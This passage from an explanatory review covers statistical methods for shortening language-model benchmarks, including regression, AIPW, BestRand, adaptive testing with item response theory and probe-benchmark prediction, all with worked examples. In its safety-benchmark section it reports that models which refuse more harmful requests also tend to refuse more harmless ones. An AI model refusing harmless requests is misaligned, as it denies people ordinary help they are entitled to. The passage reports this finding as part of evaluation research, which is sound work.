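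The second experiment was closer to what happens when a laboratory builds a better model. The reference models were the weakest half on each benchmark, and the tested models were the top 30%. The plain average was about as accurate as before, with an error of 4.6 points. The error of random sampling with regression rose from 2.9 points to 13.6. The version with 10,000 tries did worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks.

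Asking more questions hardly helped. With 200 questions instead of 50, the plain average was off by 2.0 points and the regression by 11.1. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but the regression's errors came from a rule that did not suit the stronger models. For instance, if every reference model fails a question, the regression gives that question no weight because it does not distinguish between them. A stronger model that answers it correctly then gets no increase in its estimated score.

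Strength is only one way for a new model to differ. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often two models agree on which questions they get right, beyond what chance would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that each score 80% would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Nearly every method tended to have larger errors when the tested model was less similar to the reference models. The plain average was the exception, because it does not use reference models.

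The paper also concludes that a plain random sample of twice the size beats every other method, even when the tested models are similar to the reference models. Its average errors support this only for stronger models, where the plain average missed by 3.1 points with 100 questions and the best alternative missed by 4.0 with 50. For similar models, the plain average missed by 3.3 points with 100 questions, while regression missed by 2.9 with 50.

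### A correction that survives stronger models

The best alternative was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which statisticians developed for problems with missing data. For stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, although the average improvement was only 12.6%.

AIPW also starts with a random sample and a regression, but the regression has a different job. It predicts whether the new model will get a particular question right, based on which reference models got that question right. The developer fits it to the new model's answers on the sample, then applies it to all the questions the model has not seen. With *n* sampled questions out of *N*, the estimate is

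sample score + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*) × (average prediction on the other questions − average prediction on the sample)

Suppose a model answers 50 questions sampled from a benchmark of 1,000 and gets 39 right, or 78%. The predictions average 78% on the sample and 74% on the other 950 questions, which suggests that the sample was a little easy. The estimate for the whole benchmark is 78 + 0.95 × (74 − 78), or 74.2%.

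Now suppose the predictions are all 10 points too low because the new model is unlike anything in the reference group. They average 68% on the sample and 64% elsewhere, so the difference is still −4 points and the estimate is still 74.2%. If the reference models are no help and every prediction is the same, the difference is zero and the estimate is the plain sample score. AIPW takes the level of the score from the new model's own answers and uses the reference models only to adjust for whether the sample was easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark.

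AIPW also helps less with an unusual model, because its advantage depends on good predictions, which are harder to make for such a model. On ImageNet, a large test of image recognition, AIPW with 50 images was more accurate on average than a plain sample of 100, but it was less accurate for the models least like the reference group. The advantage also shrinks as the sample grows, falling for stronger models from 12.6% with 50 questions to 2.3% with 200. A developer who does not already have question-by-question results for other models would do better to spend the money on a larger random sample.

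### The replies of 2026

Bowyer and colleagues responded with a better regression method. They first choose the question whose results best predict the reference models' total scores. They then add questions one at a time, favoring those that help predict the total but overlap little with the questions already chosen. Their regression can also account for pairs of questions, since getting both right may be more informative than the two results considered separately. They tested the method on results from public leaderboards and, in an appendix, repeated the test with stronger models.

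The table shows their results beside the earlier ones, as average error in percentage points. Zhang and colleagues used 50 questions per model, while Bowyer and colleagues used 10% of each benchmark and 30 reference models. In both cases, "stronger" means that the reference models came from the weakest half and the tested models from the top 30%.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues: similar models | Stronger models | Bowyer and colleagues: similar models | Stronger models |
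|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Best of 10,000 samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| Low-overlap questions, with improved regression | – | – | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The improved method was the most accurate for similar models but among the least accurate for stronger ones. It ranked about 8% of pairs of similar models in the wrong order. For pairs of stronger models it got 24% wrong, compared with 12% for the plain average. One likely reason is that it favours questions of medium difficulty, and a much stronger model may get all of those right. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it on models well above or below the reference group. They recommend it for tasks such as tracking versions of a model during training,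 where the new model usually resembles the old ones.

The two studies agree closely, but they are not independent, because the later one used data that the earlier team had prepared. In the later study, AIPW's lead over the plain average was small enough that it could be due to chance.

BestRand, the method in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, keeps the plain average and tries to avoid unlucky samples. To choose 100 questions from 1,000, it works as follows:

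1. Draw a random pool of 400 questions and run five existing models on them.
2. Record each of the five models' average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random sets of 100 questions from the pool.
4. Keep the set on which the five models' scores come closest to their pool averages.

Every new model then answers the questions in that set, and its score is the share it gets right. Preparation takes 2,000 answers, while running the same five models on the whole benchmark would take 5,000. Comparing the 128 sets requires no more model calls.

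Ling, Zhong and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks. With 10% of the questions, its estimates missed the full score by 2.7 points on the text benchmarks, compared with 3.2 for a plain random sample. A plain sample would need about 13.5% of the questions to do as well, according to the sampling formula. Both methods were less accurate on benchmarks for agents, where each task costs the most to run. BestRand's error there was 4.8 points, and the plain sample's was 5.5. BestRand's clearer advantage is that it makes large errors less likely. It halved the chance of an error above the levels the researchers had set, compared with three strong alternatives.

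BestRand also held up on stronger models. When the five existing models were low scorers and the tested models were high scorers, its error was 1.74 points, compared with 2.02 for a plain sample. When the existing models were older and the tested models were newer, the errors were 1.73 and 2.01. Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks did worse than a plain sample in both cases. BestRand is robust for much the same reason as AIPW, because the existing models influence which questions the new model gets but not how its answers become a score. AIPW was not among the main methods compared with BestRand, so it is unclear which of the two is better.

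Most of these methods also assume that every reference model answered the same questions, but public records rarely meet this condition. In the Every Eval Ever collection, 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by comparing the text of models' answers to similar questions. They place models that answer alike close together on a map and predict a new model's score from the scores of its neighbours.

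Borrowing from other models' results helps most when there is almost no direct evidence about the new model. On 18 tasks from the HELM collection, with one question per task, this approach missed by 13.7 points, while the plain average missed by 29.2. With eight questions per task, the plain average did better, missing by 9.2 points against 10.9, although a combination of methods missed by 7.3.

For a model that may be stronger than its predecessors, the safest choice is a random sample large enough for the decision at hand. AIPW or BestRand can improve on this modestly. A developer can cut the number of questions further when the new model closely resembles the reference models, and can check whether this still holds by occasionally running the full benchmark on a recent model.

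### A small test run every day

Some tests are designed to be short. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) has just over 100 everyday questions in 11 groups. Models have to, for example, name a bird from a photograph, count the clothes in a wardrobe, decode a cipher or find the shortest route on a transit map. A full run over 16 models costs about $50 and takes up to an hour. By comparison, one run of the Holistic Agentic Leaderboard, with nine models and nine benchmarks, cost $40,000. GardenBench runs every night, though it includes the most expensive models less often.

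Repeated testing is meant to detect when a company changes a model after release. From 17 to 31 August 2026, scores varied from day to day and the leading models changed places. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead on 17 August, and GPT-5.5 was ahead on 23 and 26 August. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and get worse after release.

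As a measure of general everyday ability, a score of 73% on about 105 questions has a margin of error of 8.5 points. Comparing a model with itself on the same questions is more precise, because the only remaining source of error is randomness in its answers. But if its answers to 20 of the questions are as unpredictable as a coin toss and the rest never change, its score could still differ by 6 points from one day to another with no change to the model.

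The scoring adds to the noise. GardenBench gives the 11 groups equal weight, and one group has only five questions, including what the date is and which model is answering. Changing one answer in that group moves the total by 1.8 points, more than the gap between the top two models. DeepSeek's two models cannot process images, so they take only four of the groups, and the same change moves their totals by 5 points. That may be why their scores fluctuated the most.

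A test like this can still detect a large change. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Fifty questions would be enough to notice a drop of that size. Averaging results over time helps detect smaller changes. In the coin-toss example, one week's average would normally be within about 2 points of the next week's, so a lasting drop of 5 points would stand out.

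The daily scores also depend on how exactly a model follows instructions. The marking program compares each answer with the correct one character by character, and Anthropic's models often lost points by adding an explanation after being instructed not to. If a company changed its model to give longer answers, the score could fall sharply even though the model's ability stayed the same.

In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped slightly between the 26th and the 27th, and on the 29th OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. Such a small overnight drop could easily be due to chance, although the timing suggests a link to the change. OpenAI's announcement is much better evidence of the change than the test result.

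## Does a test that adapts to the model need fewer questions?

GardenBench, BestRand and tinyBenchmarks each give every model the same questions. Some of those questions will be far too easy or too hard for a particular model, so its answers to them provide almost no information about its ability. An adaptive test avoids most of these questions by choosing each one based on the model's previous answers. Exam boards have used adaptive tests on people for decades, and *Position* (2023) proposed using them on AI.

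An adaptive test can often match a random sample with about twice as many questions if many similar models have already taken the full benchmark. Published savings are much larger, up to 99.9%, mainly because they are measured against the whole benchmark.

### Putting questions and models on one scale

Adaptive tests rely on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. The version that most AI researchers use gives the chance of a correct answer as

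P(correct) = logistic(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. A model one unit above a question's difficulty has a 62% chance of answering correctly if *a* is 0.5, and a 95% chance if *a* is 3. Zero on the scale is usually the average ability of the reference models.

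Researchers first fit the formula to the reference models' full results by searching for the values that make those results most probable. They then keep each question's *a* and *b* fixed and estimate only *θ* for a new model. Suppose the model answers three questions, each with *a* = 1.5, and gets those with difficulties −1 and 0 right and the one with difficulty 1 wrong. If its ability were 0, this pattern would have a probability of 0.818 × 0.5 × 0.818, or 0.33. If its ability were 2, the probability would be 0.17. The estimate is about 0.6, the ability at which the probability is highest, at 0.42.

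If the model had answered all three correctly, the probability would keep rising with ability and never reach a highest value. Most programs therefore also assume that abilities follow a bell curve around the average, which keeps estimates from becoming too extreme.

Two models that answer the same questions can get the same percentage correct but different ability estimates, because the formula gives more credit for correct answers to questions with high discrimination. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. *Position* (2025) objects that this measure of ability depends on the chosen formula, and that people can easily misread it if nobody explains this.

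The objection is fair, but ability scores seem to carry over to related tests better than percentages do. Li and colleagues ranked models on GSM8K and on the elementary mathematics questions in MMLU. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.50 using percentages and 0.74 using abilities. A developer who needs a percentage can still use the formula to predict how the model would have done on the questions it wasn't asked.

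### Why a matched question is worth more

The information in a question measures how much its answer narrows down the model's ability:

information = *a*²P(1 − P)

A question gives the most information when P is 50%. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows the effect of mismatched difficulty when *a* is 1.5.

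| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 20 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 33 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 109 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 | 454 |

Twenty questions matched to the model's ability provide 11.25 units of information, which gives a standard error of about 0.3. Twenty questions whose difficulty is two units below its ability provide 2.0 units of information, and the standard error rises to about 0.7. Questions that are too hard lose information in the same way.

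Guessing reduces the information further. If a model has a one-in-four chance of guessing the answer, a matched question provides 0.34 units of information instead of 0.56. Li and colleagues add a third number to each question to account for guessing.

Matching difficulty accounts for only part of the largest savings, which also require a few questions with very high discrimination. If a benchmark's questions were spread evenly over the four rows of the table, a random question would give 0.26 units of information on average. Random sampling would then need 43 questions to give as much information as 20 matched ones. A matched question's information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, *a*, so one with *a* = 3 gives as much as four with *a* = 1.5.

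### The test, step by step

Once the questions have their fitted values, a typical adaptive test works as follows:

1. Set the new model's estimated ability to 0.
2. Find the unused question that carries the most information at the current estimate.
3. Give the model that question and mark the answer.
4. Estimate its ability again from all its answers so far.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

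Suppose every question has *a* = 1.5 and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. The first question has difficulty 0, and a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.5. The second has difficulty 0.5, and another correct answer raises the estimate to 0.9. The third has difficulty 0.9, and a wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.6. The estimate moves less with each answer.

An adaptive test runs its questions one at a time, so 40 agent tasks of an hour each would take 40 hours. Li and colleagues report total running times of 9 to 76 seconds per model, but they replayed stored answers, so those times exclude the wait for a model to reply.

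One remedy is to choose questions in batches. Four batches of ten would reduce the wait to four hours. The first batch would need to cover a wide range of difficulty, which wastes some questions, but later batches could focus on questions near the model's level.

### How much the trials saved

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used adaptive tests to follow models through training. They fitted the formula to results for 102 reference models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of test results for models that anyone can download. They then tested six other models on six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 copies of each model saved at different stages of training. The six models had 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, and none was at the frontier.

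The researchers compared adaptive testing with random questions, scored either by percentage or by ability. The ranking error in the table is the number of places between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same ability. Fluctuation is the total movement of the score from one saved copy of the model to the next, divided by the overall change during training. Lower values are better for both measures.

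| Measure | Method | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking error | Random, percentage | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Adaptive | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | Random, percentage | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Adaptive | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

On MMLU, the adaptive test did better than random sampling on both measures with one-fiftieth as many questions. On average, though, 10 adaptive questions did slightly worse than 500 random ones, while 50 did better.

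Most of the improvement in ranking came from scoring by ability. Choosing questions adaptively accounted for most of the reduction in fluctuation when tests had 50 or more questions. In 2024, Lovish Madaan and colleagues criticised item response theory because short tests based on it made scores fluctuate more. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem with the fixed questions of tinyBenchmarks, which had a fluctuation of 30.5, but not with adaptive tests of the same length. Their method also rarely chose questions with wrong answer keys, because those tend to have low discrimination.

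Adaptive testing is especially useful for models in training. They can answer almost nothing at first and improve enormously, so no fixed set of questions suits them throughout. Adaptive testing probably helps less when all the models are at a similar level.

Li and colleagues tested their method, ATLAS, on finished models. They took more than 3,000 models from the same leaderboard, using 90% as reference models and 10% as test cases. The leaderboard covered only downloadable models, so it excluded the leading closed models. ATLAS chooses at random from the five most informative questions to avoid relying too much on one type of question.

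On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, ATLAS needed an average of 41 questions from a bank of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for estimates based on 100 randomly chosen questions.

That is a saving of over 99% compared with the whole bank. Compared with a random sample, the gain was much smaller, particularly once the researchers had converted abilities back into percentages:

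| Benchmark | ATLAS questions | Average error, in points | Random questions | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 | 100 | 2.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 | 100 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 | 100 | 4.9 |

ATLAS used 30% to 59% fewer questions than the random sample for about the same accuracy. This saving is useful when each question is expensive, but for short questions, asking 100 at random may be simpler.

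### When the new model is stronger

Fitted difficulties are unreliable for questions that no reference model solved, because there is no way to tell whether such a question is slightly or vastly too hard for those models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all these questions receive practically the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches them, and the test then has no sensible way to choose between them. ATLAS removes them from the question bank.

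Suppose the hardest question left has difficulty 3 and the new model's ability is 5. Even the best available questions are then two units too easy, and 20 of them give a standard error of 0.7 if *a* is 1.5. The large standard error is at least a warning to the developer, which the regressions that failed on stronger models did not provide. Another warning sign is that the model still gets nearly everything right late in the test, since well-matched questions should produce about as many wrong answers as right ones.

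To test ATLAS on newer models, Li and colleagues fitted it to 2,998 models released before May 2024 and applied it to 322 released later. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the average error in the percentage score rose from about 3.3 points to 4.4. At the strictest setting, the error in estimated ability rose by half. The method still worked reasonably well, but the later models were not necessarily stronger than all the earlier ones, so the result is little evidence of how well ATLAS would work after a large jump in capability. For that, the question bank would need harder questions and new reference results.

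### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of questions. ATLAS instead stops when the standard error falls below a chosen level, but always asks between 30 and 500 questions. Hofmann and colleagues tried a similar rule on one model in training, stopping when the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. The test needed about 20 questions early in training and over 80 midway through.

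The stated standard error can be too small. The 41-question HellaSwag tests normally ended at a standard error of 0.1 or less, which implies an average error of about 0.08 in the ability estimate. The actual average error was 0.157, about twice as large. The standard error calculation assumes that each question's difficulty and discrimination are known exactly and that the questions do not overlap. Either assumption could explain the gap.

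As with percentage scores, a developer can often tell whether a model is above a threshold before measuring its ability precisely. Suppose the threshold is an ability of 1 and, after 11 matched questions, the estimate is 2 with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.8, so the model is probably above the threshold. But a developer who checks after every question has many chances to stop when the model has just been lucky, and should use a wider margin.

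Some stopping rules do not need reference models. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. It estimates the uncertainty in the score as answers arrive, without changing which questions are asked. It stops the test when the 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide, or when more answers are barely narrowing it.

Pilditch tested early stopping on nine combinations of models, tasks and scoring methods. Each combination had about 200 questions, each asked ten times, for roughly 2,000 answers. Stopping early would have reduced the number of answers needed by 57% to 97% and changed the final scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were no longer at the frontier in 2026.

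Asking every question ten times gives an adaptive test a lot to cut, and Pilditch acknowledges that the savings would be smaller on leaner tests. The second stopping rule probably also ended some runs before they reached the intended precision. For a model that is right half the time, a 97% interval 5 points wide requires nearly 1,900 independent answers, but every run with right-or-wrong marking stopped after about 800 or fewer.

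Early stopping is riskier when successes are rare, because a run of failures does not rule them out. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the test runs longer. The main trial did not test this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time.

### Answers with partial credit

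Many tasks, such as translating a text or summarising a report, have no single correct answer. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing to such tasks by allowing marks between 0 and 1. The formula keeps the same shape but predicts the average mark *μ* instead of the chance of being right. Marks vary around this average with variance *kμ*(1 − *μ*), where *k* measures how noisy the marking is, and a question's information is roughly *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*k*.

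When *k* = 1, the marks are as noisy as right-or-wrong answers. In the paper's data, *k* was typically about 0.1, so one well-matched graded answer carried about 2.5 units of information, over four times as much as the matched question with *a* = 1.5. Graded marks can shorten a test considerably if the marking is sound.

The method stops testing a model once its place in the ranking is clear, and spends the remaining questions on models that are still close. When testing either of two close models would help, it favours the cheaper one. Compared with giving each model the same number of questions, the method used 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less, with a small loss of accuracy.

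Balkır and colleagues tested an adaptive ranking method on 21 models, including GPT, Gemini and Llama models, with five tasks and nine combinations of task and scoring method. They repeatedly held out four models, used the other 17 as reference models, and ranked the four with about 22 questions each, or 2% of the full test. The adaptive method put roughly one pair of models in eight in the wrong order, compared with one in five when the same number of questions was chosen at random.

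The method also gives a confidence level for each comparison. Its confident comparisons were right 99% of the time, but it called 51% of pairs ties, when only 26% were ties on the full test. The 2% figure also leaves out the testing of the reference models. The researchers calculate that a developer would have to evaluate about 70 new models on a benchmark before the savings made up for that testing.

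### Savings in safety tests

In 2026, researchers reported some of the largest reductions in question count on safety benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which reflects its usual behavior rather than its capability. WMDP-Bio is an exception because it tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The statistics are the same as for capability tests, with a safe response counted as a correct answer.

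Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, looked for the number of adaptive questions needed to rank ten unseen models with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. The last column gives the correlation for the better of two random methods with the same number of questions.

| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive questions needed | Saving | Random questions, same length |
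|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.74 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.79 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.75 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | – | 0.97 |

On HarmBench, randomly chosen questions did at least as well as the adaptive test, so adaptive testing did not produce the saving. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 after about 556 questions, while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000. The adaptive test's advantage over random selection was generally larger on benchmarks where discrimination varied widely between questions, but SafetyBench was an exception.

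On AIR-Bench, six questions are enough to rank models but not to check every category of risk. The benchmark covers 314 categories, so a six-question test leaves at least 308 untested, and a model that ranks well overall could be unsafe in any of those.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied eight benchmarks and 192 models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. Asking ten questions instead of the full benchmark cut the cost by 97% to 99%. With 50 questions, however, random sampling was at least as accurate as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. For the combined score over all eight, 25 adaptive questions did as well as about 55 random ones.

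They also found that no single ability underlies all eight benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single "safety" scale would combine a desirable trait with an undesirable one. A single scale can also cause problems in capability testing. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with one ability scale for all six of their benchmarks than with a separate scale for each.

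### How many reference models?

Human exams typically have thousands of test-takers and far fewer questions, while AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined whether the theory still works under these conditions. They simulated answers using realistic question difficulties and model abilities from six widely used benchmarks, so they knew the true values. They tested three versions of the theory and four ways of fitting it, covering 18,000 combinations of conditions.

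The traditional fitting methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle them, but gave unreliable rankings and question values when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports that the values fitted to individual questions were poor with 30 models. Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers simulate answers from their fitted statistical model and check whether refitting it to those answers recovers the same values.

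*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It estimated question difficulties from the results of 12 models, then re-estimated them with each model left out in turn. The new estimates had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. However, each new set used 11 of the same 12 models, so the estimates could agree closely and still be wrong for other models. Difficulty is also easier to estimate than discrimination, on which adaptive tests depend heavily.

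Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked discrimination by splitting their models into two halves, fitting the formula to one half and picking the 25 questions with the highest discrimination. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. If a question happens to separate a small group of models perfectly, its fitted discrimination has no upper limit, and an adaptive test will favour it. When a question's difficulty matches the model's ability, a fitted *a* of 3 instead of the true 1.5 makes the question appear four times as informative as it is. Discouraging extreme values during fitting raised the 28% and 38% to 68% and 76%.

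Another remedy is to account for the uncertainty when choosing questions. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) used 12 models and 29,309 questions to compare the usual measure of information with the same measure averaged over each question's plausible difficulties. With 400 questions, averaging raised the rank correlation with the full ranking from 0.55 to 0.86. Random questions achieved 0.87, and neither method reliably beat them at any test length.

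Mandujano Reyes also found that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models had clearly different abilities, but the models did not necessarily perform almost equally. The uncertainty probably comes mostly from fitting an ability scale to 12 models, since with so many questions the margin of error on a percentage score is below one point.

A new, difficult benchmark may have full results for only a few dozen models, perhaps just a handful of them near the frontier. In that case, a random sample of questions is safer. Adaptive testing makes more sense for a benchmark with hundreds of earlier results, or for a developer who tests many versions of similar models.

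### Comparing models that took different tests

In the ATLAS trials, two models' tests shared only 11% to 23% of their questions on average. The common scale is meant to make the models' abilities comparable anyway, but this depends on how accurately the questions' difficulties were fitted. If a question is easy for one family of models and hard for another, a single difficulty will be wrong for at least one of them.

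Giving two models different questions also makes the comparison between them less precise than giving both the same questions. If each model's estimated ability has a standard error of 0.3, the difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8, so a smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a fixed set of informative questions when comparability matters most. On the benchmarks where such a set beat random selection, it cut the number of questions by 80% to 99.8%. But a fixed set cannot adjust to an unfamiliar model. Balkır and colleagues ranked three models from families absent from the reference group. A fixed set produced a perfect ranking on five of the nine combinations but a roughly reversed one on two. The adaptive test was better on average and much better on those two.

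When two models score close together, a developer can give both every question that either received. If their tests have 41 questions each and share about seven, each model would answer about 75 in total, and the developer could compare the models directly.

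## Can a few benchmarks predict the rest?

A developer with 40 benchmarks to run can shorten each one, but skipping most of them would save more. This is possible if scores on a few, known as probe benchmarks, predict the scores on the rest.

### Why scores rise and fall together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, correlate closely with scores on competition mathematics. This is probably partly because very different tests need some of the same skills, such as following instructions and keeping track of many steps. Developers also tend to improve everything at once, since more computing power and better training data help with most tasks.

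In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor contributes to people's performance on all mental tests. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor explained 85% of the variation in 591 language models' scores on 12 benchmarks. A year earlier, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac took their models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues point out in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) that most entries there are adaptations of a small set of base models. The 85% figure is therefore not a reliable guide to today's leading models.

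The strength of a general factor also depends on how widely the models differ. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and something specific to the benchmark, and the specific part typically varies by 5 points. If general ability varies by 15 points, two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.90. Among leading models whose general ability varies by only 3 points, the correlation is 0.26. A few benchmarks can therefore separate strong models from weak ones very well but poorly predict which of two leading models will do better on another test.

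### What "rank 2" means

Benchmark results can be put in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, where each cell holds the model's score minus the benchmark's average. The table has rank 1 if every cell is the product of one number for the model, its strength, and one number for the benchmark, its sensitivity. For example, a model with strength 2 would score 10 points above average on a benchmark with sensitivity 5.

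In a rank-2 table, each model and each benchmark has a second number, and each cell is the sum of two products. If the same model's second number is −1 and the benchmark's is 3, the model scores 10 − 3 = 7 points above average. Real scores never fit exactly, so a table is nearly rank 2 if two products capture most of the pattern and a third mainly captures noise.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, but found scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. They merged near-duplicates, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 2,604 pairs (23.3%). The models ranged from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the strongest when the researchers finalized the dataset in May 2026.

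The best evidence for rank 2 comes from hiding some of the scores and predicting them from the rest. The error was lowest with two factors and rose with more. The researchers also examined blocks of the table with no gaps, where two factors explained 91% to 98% of the variation. This is weaker evidence because the blocks were small. One had 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors were bound to explain much of the variation.

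The first factor is general capability, and a model with more of it tends to score higher on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates coding and handling long texts from competition mathematics and web research by agents. It does not rank models by strength. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research that links this factor to how much a model has trained on each kind of task.

### How BenchPress fills in the table

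Their prediction method, BenchPress, uses a technique from recommender systems, which estimate how someone would rate a film from that person's other ratings and from people with similar tastes. It has four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)). This stretches both ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%.
2. For each benchmark, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same footing.
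3. Find the numbers that best reproduce the known scores, and use them to predict the missing ones.
4. Reverse the first two steps to turn the predictions back into percentages.

After step 2, every benchmark has an average of zero, and the prediction in step 3 is

*m* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

where *m* is the model's average over its known scores, *u*₁ and *u*₂ describe the model, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ describe the benchmark. The program starts with random values. It holds the benchmark numbers fixed while it finds the best model numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats until the values settle. A penalty on large values makes it less likely to fit accidents in the data. BenchPress therefore uses three numbers per model, its average and two corrections, although the table is nearly rank 2.

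Suppose a new model is one standard deviation above average on the benchmarks it has taken, and the two corrections add 0.25 standard deviations for another benchmark. If that benchmark has an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the converted scale, the prediction is −0.5 + 0.8 × (1 + 0.25) = 0.5, which converts back to 62%. Without the corrections, the prediction would be 57%.

When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points. They also had GPT-5.5 predict the same scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 with them. The names probably helped because GPT-5.5 knew the models' reputations or remembered published scores.

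### Five probe benchmarks

To choose the probes, the researchers tried every benchmark on its own and kept the one that gave the lowest error over the whole table. They then repeatedly added whichever benchmark reduced the error most. They did this once with all benchmarks and once with only the cheap ones.

| Probe set | First five benchmarks chosen | Median error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any benchmark | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 |
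| Cheap benchmarks only | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 |

Both sets consist mostly of science, mathematics, programming and puzzles. Using only cheap benchmarks adds just 0.6 points to the error.

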